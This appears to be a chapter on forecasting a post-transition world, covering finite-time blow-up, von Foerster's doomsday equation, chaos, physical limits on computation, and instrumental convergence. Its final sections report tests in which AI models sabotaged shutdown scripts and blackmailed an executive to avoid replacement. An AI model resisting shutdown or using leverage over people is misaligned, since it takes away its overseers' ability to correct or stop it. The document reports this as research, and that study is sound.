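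Without such a rule, we have to rely on judgement. *Beyond Uncertainty* points out that although each new possibility takes us by surprise, we seem to learn which situations are likely to produce such surprises. An explorer of an unmapped coast should expect several, while a ludo player rarely meets an outcome she hadn't thought of. Similarly, a forecaster of the post-transition world needs only a small catch-all for the question of whether large-scale computing will use energy, but a very large one for how the new minds will spend their time.

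### Growth that reaches infinity

Another argument for unpredictability comes from mathematics, where a singularity is often a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. Vinge did not use the word in that sense, but the argument deserves an answer because ordinary equations can have solutions that become infinite in a finite time.

Let *x* be the size of a population or an economy, and suppose that it grows in proportion to its own square:

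d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*².

The percentage growth rate here is *ax*, so it rises as *x* rises, whereas with compound interest it stays the same. If *x* is 1 at the start and *a* is 0.05 a year, growth begins at 5 per cent a year and is 10 per cent a year when *x* reaches 2.

To solve the equation, we put everything involving *x* on one side, which gives d*x*/*x*² = 0.05 d*t*. Adding up both sides from the start to year *t* gives 1 − 1/*x* = 0.05*t*, so

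*x* = 20 / (20 − *t*).

In year 10, *x* is 2. It reaches 20 in year 19 and becomes infinite in year 20, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up. At a constant 5 per cent, it would be only about 2.7 in year 20. The first doubling takes ten years, the second five, and the third two and a half. Since 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on adds up to 20, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

For year 21, the formula gives −20, which is meaningless for a population. No real population can be infinite, so the equation must have stopped describing this one at some time before year 20. The equation's failure does not show that nobody can know anything about year 21.

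In the 1998 exchange, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that a "resistive term" is enough to remove any singularity. We can see how by adding one that stops growth when *x* reaches 100:

d*x*/d*t* = 0.05*x*²(1 − *x*/100).

Growth now starts almost exactly as before, and *x* reaches 2 after 10.1 years, 20 after 19.6 years and 50 after about 20.5 years. About a year later it comes within one per cent of 100. It never becomes infinite, and the equation gives a sensible answer for every later date.

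Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see how the resistance would manifest itself. The main difficulty is that the resistance is hard to detect early on. In year 15, the equation with the ceiling gives a value only about 5 per cent below that of the equation without one. If the measurements have errors of that size, nobody can tell from them whether there is a ceiling, let alone whether it is at 100 or at a million. Somebody living through the early part of such a curve needs other evidence about where it will level off, such as knowledge of what the growth uses up.

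### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, applied an equation of this kind to the human population. Animals that share a limited space compete, so crowding usually slows population growth. The three researchers suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might improve its living conditions and grow faster.

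They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This has almost the same form as 20/(20 − *t*). The estimates typically differed from the curve by only about 7 per cent, and *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* still calls the fit extremely accurate. At 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the population becomes infinite.

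The three gave this date a margin of error of five and a half years. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

Von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population was conditional, and he did not expect it to come true. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that the calculation assumed humanity would avoid large-scale disaster, set up a cooperative world society and develop an unlimited food supply. He and his colleagues hoped that governments would prevent the outcome by reducing birth rates. The forecast did well at first. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up paper was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that the population was still ahead of the forecast curve in 1994, halfway to the date.

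The table compares the equation with the actual population, in billions of people at the middle of each year.

| Year | Von Foerster's equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

In early October 2026, with five weeks to go, the equation gave about 1.7 trillion people, and there were about 8.3 billion.

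The fact-checkers at Faktoje (2024) note that the growth rate had been falling since the 1960s, mainly because people were having fewer children. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that the data diverged from the model's curve around 2000 and attributes this to the model leaving out finite resources. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a term that limits growth and fits the whole record reasonably well. But a good fit doesn't show that the explanation is right. Birth rates fell furthest in rich countries with plenty of food, which is not what we would expect if scarcity were the cause.

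*End of the world in 2026?* also reports that a doomsday around 2100 fits the data reasonably well if we adjust the exponent. The original margin of five and a half years allowed for errors in the data but not for the possibility that the equation was wrong, which was by far the larger risk. People who fit curves to economic growth face the same risk, as a later section discusses.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends explains what went wrong. A law holds everywhere, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it and can reverse when they change. The faster growth of larger populations was a trend, although it had lasted nearly two thousand years. In *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), Perone made this criticism of Ray Kurzweil, who forecast the singularity from exponential trends in technology. Perone said he was disputing only the claim that the predictions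 are scientific, not the predictions themselves. His criticism also applies to anyone who argues from a steep curve that prediction must end, because that conclusion also depends on the curve continuing.

Von Foerster's equation gives no figure for 14 November 2026, but demographers can still forecast a population of about 8.3 billion, much as on the day before. In 2024, the United Nations projected that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. That projection may also be wrong, but it draws on evidence of falling birth rates that von Foerster did not have.

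### Small errors that grow

MacIntyre also thought that trivial accidents limit prediction. William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill, and Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo. No plan can allow for every such accident. Chaos theory makes this idea precise. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so we can know its rules perfectly and still be unable to predict its later state.

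AI Impacts analysed an idealised pinball table on which a ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small distance *d*. When two balls on parallel paths a distance *d* apart hit a curved disc, they strike it at slightly different angles, so the angle between their new paths is at least 2*d*/*R*, where *R* is the radius of the disc. By the time they have travelled the distance *L* to the next disc, they are at least 2*dL*/*R* apart. Since *R* is 2 cm and *L* is at least 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

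If the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, so it grows to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc.

If the initial error is *d*, we can predict log(2 cm / *d*) / log 5 bounces before the error reaches 2 cm.

| Initial error | Bounces we can predict |
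|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| 1 nanometre | 10 |
| Width of an atom | 12 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision adds only about four bounces to the forecast. In every chaotic system, the time over which useful prediction is possible (the forecast horizon) grows with the logarithm of the precision.

A superintelligence would face the same limit. AI Impacts grants that it might build better cameras and more precise pinball tables, and so predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than we can. But below the scale of an atom, quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining the ball's position more precisely without making its speed less certain. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the rules are already known. MacIntyre made a similar point about hypothetical computers that could simulate human behaviour, compete with one another and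 make decisions. He argued that they too would be unable to foresee their own conceptual innovations, and would still be vulnerable to power cuts.

Good pinball players avoid the problem by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps where its path is predictable. Minds with enough power might similarly replace chaotic surroundings with orderly ones on a large scale. We could then forecast some things about their world more easily than about ours. MacIntyre doubted that anybody could do this to a whole society. The attempt would require an organisation that was itself predictable, and he cited studies of firms which suggested that such organisations cope badly with change. But those firms employed humans, and minds that can copy themselves might not have the same trouble.

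Chaos limits weather forecasts but doesn't prevent every kind of long-range forecast. Meteorologists can predict the weather in useful detail for about ten days and think the limit is roughly two weeks. Better satellites and much faster computers have lengthened useful forecasts by only about a day per decade. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 15 July 2060, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January that year, because the tilt of the Earth's axis gives the northern hemisphere more sunlight in July, and small disturbances in the air don't affect the tilt. Climate scientists use conditions like these to forecast averages and ranges rather than individual storms.

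We can use the same method to forecast the post-transition world only if we know which conditions will hold there. Averages from the human past may not help, just as London's rainfall records would not help predict its weather if the Earth's axis tipped over.

Accidents in history also don't always average out as storms do. Suppose two rival projects are days away from building the first superhuman mind, and one loses because its chief engineer catches a cold. If the winner's values are then locked in for a million years, the cold will have determined one of the most important facts about the later world, and no forecaster, human or superhuman, could have foreseen it. Such a forecaster is in the position of Maxwell's walker on the ridge. She can't tell which project will win, but she can give each a probability and try to work out what would follow if it did.

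## Forecasts from the limits of physics and computation

Whichever of those rival projects wins, the minds it creates will be made of matter and use energy, so we can forecast some things about them without knowing what they want or how they think. We take a law of physics, calculate the most that anything subject to it could do, and predict that nobody will do more. The forecast is as reliable as the law and the calculation. This is one way to rule out some futures, as Nielsen proposed.

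### Signals no faster than light

According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, anybody who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has observed either, and physicists have good theoretical reasons to think both are impossible.

Suppose a post-transition civilisation fills a region 1,000 light years across. News from one edge takes at least 1,000 years to reach the opposite edge. A central government doesn't shorten this, because the news takes 500 years to reach it and its orders take another 500 years to reach the far side. The civilisation as a whole therefore can't coordinate its response to an event at its edge in under 1,000 years, however intelligent its members are.

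The bound applies only to responses, so the two edges could still act at the same moment if their founders had agreed on a date before setting out. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that colonies might keep to decisions made before launch even after losing contact with one another. The speed of light therefore does not imply that a large civilisation must break up into independent states.

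Delays matter more to faster minds. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, which would feel like 15 days to a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person. A signal sent straight through the Earth would seem to take about twelve hours. If the new minds are that fast, any thinking that depends on quick exchanges will have to happen in a small space. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) contrasts the human brain, which is compact but has very little energy to use, with a computer built around a star, which could face long delays.

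### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy cost for erasing information. To erase a bit is to set a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. Beforehand the cell may hold 0 or 1, and afterwards it can hold only 0. Physicists measure this kind of uncertainty about a system's state as entropy. A cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. After erasure, its entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy doesn't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses. Adding heat *Q* to surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, so

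*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. A civilisation that captured all of it and ran its computers at 300 kelvin could erase roughly 10⁴⁷ bits a second, and fewer than 10⁶⁵ over the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Some tasks that are easy to describe need far more. Suppose a machine tries to break a code by testing every possible 256-bit key, and erases one bit for each key. There are about 10⁷⁷ keys, so the search would use the lifetime output of more than two trillion Suns, several times the number of stars in our galaxy.

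This forecast depends on the computer's temperature and method. Erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold, so at 10 kelvin the search would need only tens of billions of Suns. A clever codebreaker would also look for a weakness in the code instead of testing every key. And a computer doesn't have to erase a bit at each step. It can store all its intermediate results, output the answer and then retrace its steps to return to its starting state. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even a civilisation that always computed this way would have to erase some bits to correct errors and prepare fresh memory. Landauer's bound therefore limits computation only to the extent that it involves erasing bits.

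### New limits in old laws

People sometimes say that after a singularity, anything the laws of physics allow will become possible, so prediction is pointless. Nielsen called this the Defeatist Hypothesis and replied that even if it is correct, we still have a great deal to learn about what the laws allow.

For example, in 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states. A quantum bit can be 0, 1 or a combination of both. Suppose a machine copies 0s and 1s correctly. Quantum mechanics then implies that if we give it an equal combination, it will produce two bits that always match when we measure them. Two true copies would be independent, so they would disagree half the time. A machine that copies 0s and 1s therefore can't also copy the combination. The proof uses only elementary facts known since the 1920s, so physicists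 could have found this limit more than fifty years earlier.

Nielsen's example from computer science is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous network of logic gates from a short description of the network. For the hardest cases, the time an ordinary computer needs provably grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. Nielsen inferred that even cases of modest size are impossible to solve in practice. He also wrote that the proof covers quantum computers. Nobody has proved that, though most computer scientists would expect it to be true.

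Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain, even after a singularity. Nielsen conceded that such limits are arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about politics or economics after a singularity.

### What a limit leaves open

A limit rules out some outcomes. To predict which of the others will happen, we usually also have to assume how close to the limit anybody will want to go, or which of several limits matters most.

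*Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026), an astronomy paper about how to look for alien computers, shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose a civilisation runs its computers on starlight. If it is short of energy, it should keep them cold by putting them far from the star, because a joule can erase thirty times as many bits at 10 kelvin as at 300. If it is short of building material, it should run them hot, because cold surfaces radiate little heat. Radiating one watt takes about a thousandth of a square metre of radiator at 300 kelvin, but nearly 900 square metres at 10 kelvin. The same laws therefore lead to opposite forecasts, and Garrett accepts that nobody can settle in advance which shortage a real civilisation would face.

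Both forecasts nevertheless agree on the total amount of heat. Energy doesn't disappear, so a civilisation that takes in a star's light must store the energy, beam it away or give it off as heat. Garrett explains that storing and beaming can't go on indefinitely at the rate a star shines, since chemical stores, for instance, soon fill up. We can therefore forecast that if the new minds use most of the Sun's output for a long time, the solar system will give off about as much energy in waste heat as they use. Freeman Dyson made the argument in 1960, and astronomers have been looking for such heat around other stars ever since.

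### Bostrom's wave of colonisation

Bostrom's forecast of a wave of colonisation at a substantial fraction of the speed of light combines a physical limit with claims about engineering and motives.

The speed of light sets the most secure limit. If the first probes leave Earth in 2100, none of them will be more than 900 light years away in the year 3000, whoever sends them and for whatever reason. The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits how far they can ever get. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 4 billion light years away, and that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach galaxies now about 13 billion light years away.

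Whether anyone can build such probes is an engineering question. Armstrong and Sandberg had earlier calculated that a civilisation with sufficiently advanced technology could use the resources of one solar system to send colonising machines to nearly every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. Their calculation makes building the probes plausible, but it depends on self-replicating machines, which nobody has yet made on anything like the required scale.

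No law of physics implies that a superintelligence would want to launch the probes. If a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 that the probes are possible and, given that they are, 0.6 that somebody launches the wave, her credence in Bostrom's forecast is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Her credence in the 900-light-year limit can still be close to 1.

John Smart's transcension hypothesis holds that advanced civilisations instead turn inward towards dense, efficient computing and lose interest in expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies that they might do both, keeping most of their activity at home while sending cheap probes to nearby stars. That would still be expansion, though not necessarily the fast wave Bostrom described. Agents with very different goals might still want the resources that expansion brings, as the next section discusses.

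### Whether to wait for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues used Landauer's bound to forecast what a very advanced civilisation would do with its resources. The bound says that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will have cooled to around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and the surroundings will get no colder after that. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. On these figures, the mass of the Earth, converted entirely into energy, could power more computation then than the whole observable universe could now.

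The three authors concluded that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should expand early to secure raw materials and then lie dormant until the universe is cold. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, as some animals do, and proposed it as a reason we see no aliens.

Two years later, Charles Bennett, one of the founders of the physics of computation, replied with Hanson and Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They accepted Landauer's principle and the cooling of the universe, but rejected an unstated assumption that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the radiation that fills space. It can go into anything that has not yet reached its maximum entropy.

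For example, suppose one kilogram of water is at 77°C and another is at 17°C. Heat flowing from the hot water to the cold can drive an ideal engine, which can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cooler water. By the time both are at 47°C, the machine can have erased about 4 × 10²⁴ bits. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of outer space, so waiting for space to cool wouldn't increase it. Starting now loses nothing, because the water keeps all its energy, and its owner can still use that later with a colder sky as the heat sink. If she just lets the hot and cold water mix, they will also end up at 47°C, but without erasing any bits.

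The universe today is full of such differences, for example between hot stars and cold planets. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation would have a reason to wait only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every difference within it. Until then, the cooling of the universe is another reason to take control of more matter. In Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that each step of a computation uses less energy if the computer runs slowly. An advanced civilisation might therefore choose to run its computers slowly, but it should still start as soon as it can.

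Bennett and colleagues warn that their model leaves out features of the real, expanding universe that might undermine both sides' conclusions, so their reply may not be final. Still, these three people, using known physics, found a gap in an argument about what civilisations far beyond ours would do over the next trillion years. Someone who believes in total unpredictability could say that the aestivation forecast was worthless from the start, but would then have to say the same of the corrected claim. That claim is that starting to compute now needn't reduce the number of bits a civilisation can eventually erase, and it doesn't depend on what the civilisation wants.

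### If the laws turn out to be wrong

Minds that did a century's worth of science in a year might discover that our physics is mistaken, but they would still have to account for the experiments we have already done. Einstein's theory replaced Newton's but gives almost the same predictions for slow-moving objects, where Newton's had passed many tests. A theory that replaces Einstein's might allow faster-than-light signals under conditions that nobody has tried. It might also add new limits, as Einstein's did by introducing a maximum speed.

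A forecaster who gives a 5 per cent probability to some undiscovered means of signalling faster than light can still be at least 95 per cent confident that a civilisation 1,000 light years across can't respond as a whole in under 1,000 years. This follows from the earlier rule for possibilities that nobody has thought of.

Some bounds deserve more confidence than others. John Norton disputes the usual derivations of Landauer's principle, though other physicists answer that it follows from basic thermodynamics and agrees with experiments. A forecast can also fail even if the law behind it is correct. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be unexpected ways round even well-tested physics. For example, someone who used Landauer's bound in 1965 to calculate the most computing that any civilisation could ever do would have been wrong, because Bennett showed in 1973 how to compute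 without erasing information.

A superintelligence might even alter the laws of physics. Sandberg and colleagues consider whether anyone could change dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, and think it unlikely. Any change would have to begin in one place and would probably spread no faster than light, so distant regions would be unaffected until it arrived. Even a slight change might release enough energy to be catastrophic.

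Yudkowsky seemed to go further in 1998. He wrote that our assumptions about the world ultimately rest on evolution, the macroscopic laws of physics or "mortal game theory", and that "None of these principles survive." The macroscopic laws he had in mind describe the behaviour of everyday objects, such as a basketball in flight. He considered the basketball hideously wasteful, because a vast number of particles that could be computing only trace out a simple curve. He thought a superintelligence would turn the ball into a computer and use a tiny part of it to simulate the flight.

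If he is right, there may be no basketballs after a singularity, and forecasts about how they bounce will be useless. But his argument depends on the particles still obeying quantum mechanics, since otherwise nobody could know that they would make a good computer. That computer would also be limited by the speed of light and the second law of thermodynamics. Yudkowsky then asked whether superhuman agents would face limited resources. They will if nothing travels faster than light, because they can reach only a finite amount of matter by any given date.

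## Forecasts from the goals of the agents in control

The laws of physics limit how much starlight a civilisation can capture, but whoever is in control may want nearly all of it or almost none. If we know what they want, we can rule out many futures that physics allows. For example, if a superintelligence runs the solar system and cares above all about keeping the Earth's forests alive, we can forecast with some confidence that there will be forests, though we still cannot say how it will protect them, because of Vingean uncertainty.

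### Three routes to a prediction

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't work out an agent's goals from its intelligence alone. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A mind could apply that skill to almost any goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island. He called this the orthogonality thesis.

Some philosophers object that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replied that a being can be very good at planning without being rational in that sense. He used Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

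If Bostrom is right, we can't assume that all superintelligences will come to want the same things. But he thought there were at least three other ways to predict what they would pursue.

Competent design is one basis for predicting what an agent will do. If the designers can give an agent the goal they choose, and the goal stays fixed, we can predict that the agent will pursue it. A forecaster then needs to know who will build the agent and what they will want it to do. This method depends on the designers' skill, which is still limited. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a computer game, but also came to value the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may not notice such a mistake in a more advanced system, because its workings are hard to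 interpret and it may have reasons to hide its goals.

A digital mind's goals may also be predictable through inheritance. If engineers build the mind by copying a human brain in detail, it may keep that person's motives, perhaps even after upgrades make it superintelligent. Bostrom warned that the copying or the upgrades could easily corrupt those motives. We also have little experience of what people want once they can have nearly anything.

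The last way to predict what an agent will do is from convergent instrumental reasons, and it works even if we know almost nothing about the agent's final goals. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps with something else, as people have a reason to earn money whatever they plan to spend it on. Bostrom thought this method would become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because they would be more likely to notice what actually helps them reach their goals.

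### The same means for different ends

The AI researcher Omohundro (2008) had already argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it.

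Bostrom's version of the argument, the instrumental convergence thesis, has four steps:

1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. Certain means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
3. An intelligent agent will probably recognise this.
4. So many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means, even if their final goals differ.

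He discussed five such means, and noted exceptions to each.

| Means | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A program with exact copies of itself may not mind losing one |
| Keeping the same final goal | A later self with a different goal would stop working towards this one | Others may refuse to deal with an agent unless it adopts a goal of keeping its promises |
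| Better thinking | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Reliable experts can advise it more cheaply |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | A world ruler may avoid inventions that would help rebels |
| More resources | Most large projects need matter and energy | Rivals already hold everything within reach |

The sea squirt is a natural example of the exception for better thinking. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then needs its brain less and digests part of it.

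Resource gathering is the most important case for forecasting, because an agent that does it on a large scale changes the world in ways we can describe in advance. Even an agent with a modest goal can have a reason to keep using more resources. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again, with a smaller benefit each time. It has a reason to continue as long as no other action seems better. An agent that cares only about its home planet could also use distant matter to build defences around it. Sending out one self-replicating probe might be enough to start collecting that matter, so even a small benefit could justify sending it.

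These examples assume that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, however small the advantage. An agent that stops when the result is good enough would make its 32 paperclips and do nothing more.

Even if the thesis is true, the forecast is only that a superintelligence will look for energy and use it, not how.

### Ninety goals out of a hundred

The phrase "a wide range of final goals" suggests a count of goals, but to get a probability, a forecaster also has to judge how likely each goal is. Suppose a forecaster lists 100 final goals that a superintelligence might have, and more energy would help with 90 of them. If she considers all 100 equally likely, her credence that the superintelligence has a goal that more energy would serve is 0.9.

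But developers don't draw goals out of a hat. Perhaps the other ten goals are modest ones, such as answering people's questions and then waiting, and she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the developers will succeed in building an agent with one of those. Her credence then falls to 0.4, although more energy still serves 90 goals out of 100. In general, if *w*₁ is her credence that the agent has the first goal, *w*₂ her credence that it has the second, and so on, then

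P(more energy serves its goal) = the sum of *w*ᵢ over every goal *i* that more energy serves.

The formula doesn't use the number of goals on the list. That number is arbitrary because it depends on how finely she divides the goals, just as the principle of indifference gives different answers for different lists of outcomes. If she divides one of the modest goals into 101 slightly different versions, she has 200 goals, and more energy helps achieve only 45 per cent of them.

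She can make a forecast without exact credences. If she is sure only that the ten modest goals have a total probability between 0.1 and 0.4, her credence that more energy would serve the agent's goal is between 0.6 and 0.9. She also has to estimate how likely the agent is to seek more energy. If she puts that probability at 0.8 when more energy would help and at zero otherwise, her overall probability that the agent will seek more is between 0.48 and 0.72. This forecast depends on her beliefs about developers and agents as well as on the list of possible goals.

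### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made the counting argument mathematically precise. It models an agent in a world with a finite number of states. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and the agent always acts in the way that earns the most reward.

In a simple version, the agent starts with two options. It can let somebody switch it off for good, or it can stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. It is very patient, so only the final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and in those cases the agent should let itself be switched off. In the other 18 it should stay on. If there were 999 rooms and every final state had a different reward, being off would be best in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

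Turner and colleagues' proof rests on swapping rewards. If being off is best under some assignment, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the first room gives a new assignment under which staying on is best. No two assignments give the same new one this way, so at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour shutdown. The same reasoning works in larger worlds if the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open to it after another.

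The theorems also define power precisely. An agent's power in a given state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over possible goals, so an agent with more options has more power. For example, suppose each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off can expect a reward of 1/2, one that can choose the better of two rooms can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three can expect 3/4.

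The action that gives an agent more power can be the worse choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues found an example in which one action keeps three final states available, while the other leads more directly to only two of those three. The first action gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but is the better choice for only a third of goals.

The researchers make the strong assumptions that the agent behaves optimally, that it can see the full state of its world, and that every way of rearranging the rewards counts equally. They acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good goal. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

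In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the first assumption by extending the results to a wide range of decision procedures that need not be optimal. The main requirement is that people can redirect the procedure towards different outcomes by changing its settings. This answers the objection that no real system is perfectly rational, but it doesn't show how likely each setting is.

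### Objections to convergence

Thorstad thinks we can learn very little from the theorems about how a given agent will behave. He imagines deciding whether to help an old lady across the street, where he values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange those values among the four actions, and in 18 of them one of the crimes has the highest value. It doesn't follow that he is three times as likely to commit a crime as to help her, because his upbringing made some of these arrangements much more likely than others. Thorstad expects the same of an intelligent agent with reasonable though imperfect training.

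He also adds to the agent's world a place called Dreamland, which has a very large number of harmless states, such as counting sheep, and which nobody can leave. By the theorems' way of counting, most goals now favour going to Dreamland. If this is a good forecast, people could make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. If it isn't, because an agent would see all these states as much the same, then counting states is also a poor guide to how agents will respond to shutdown. A defender can reply that the rooms outside Dreamland differ in ways that agents are likely to care about. This is reasonable, but it relies on knowing something about what agents care about, which the counting argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

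In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asked what an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it is somewhat more likely to favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its present desires. Whether it would favour gaining power is less clear. When an early action opens up more choices later, more plans begin with that action, which favours power, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. Gallow told a critic that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the critic's example. One reply is that his simplest model leaves out the chance to improve one's position for later, which is the main reason anybody gathers resources. The case for convergence is stronger with several stages of planning, though Gallow's answer suggests that we can't take its strength for granted.

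Bostrom's argument needs an account of how a means "promotes" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) considered two accounts. On one, a means promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, and on the other, if it fits the goal in the right way. Sharadin argued that both accounts undermine the frightening conclusions people draw from convergence. A forecaster might avoid the word "promotes" by asking whether, for an agent that compares the expected results of its options, gathering energy would have the best expected result. She would then have to compare gathering energy with everything else the agent could do, because showing that energy would be useful is not enough.

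Thorstad makes a similar distinction between what would help an agent and what it will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and the law. He separates three claims:

- Certain means would help with many goals.
- Many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means.
- They will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future in a catastrophe.

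Thorstad argues that the usual arguments for danger from AI need the third claim, while their supporters mostly defend the first. For forecasting the post-transition world, the second is often enough. If we correctly predict that the agents in control will gather a large share of the Sun's energy, we will have predicted something important about their world, whether or not they share the energy with humans. So his argument about catastrophe could be entirely correct and this forecast could still hold. His point that counting doesn't give probabilities affects the forecast more directly.

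### What AI systems do in tests

Thorstad thinks that systems that understand human morality well are unlikely to misread their goals as badly as the convergence argument requires. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model that describes the right action may not take it, so tests in which models could act are also relevant.

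Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested OpenAI's model o3 in 2025. The model worked through simple maths problems on a computer until it received a message that the machine would shut down when it asked for the next problem. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

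This roughly fits the convergence argument, since a model can't finish its problems after a shutdown. A simpler explanation is that o3 was told both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and the instructions didn't make clear which took priority. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made clear in the instructions that shutdown took priority, the models stopped interfering. Palisade later found that some newer models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to, so unclear instructions may not be the whole explanation.

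*Agentic Misalignment*, a different test that Anthropic published that year, covered 16 models from several companies. Each model managed the email of an invented firm. The messages showed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. In the main version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. In another version, they asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

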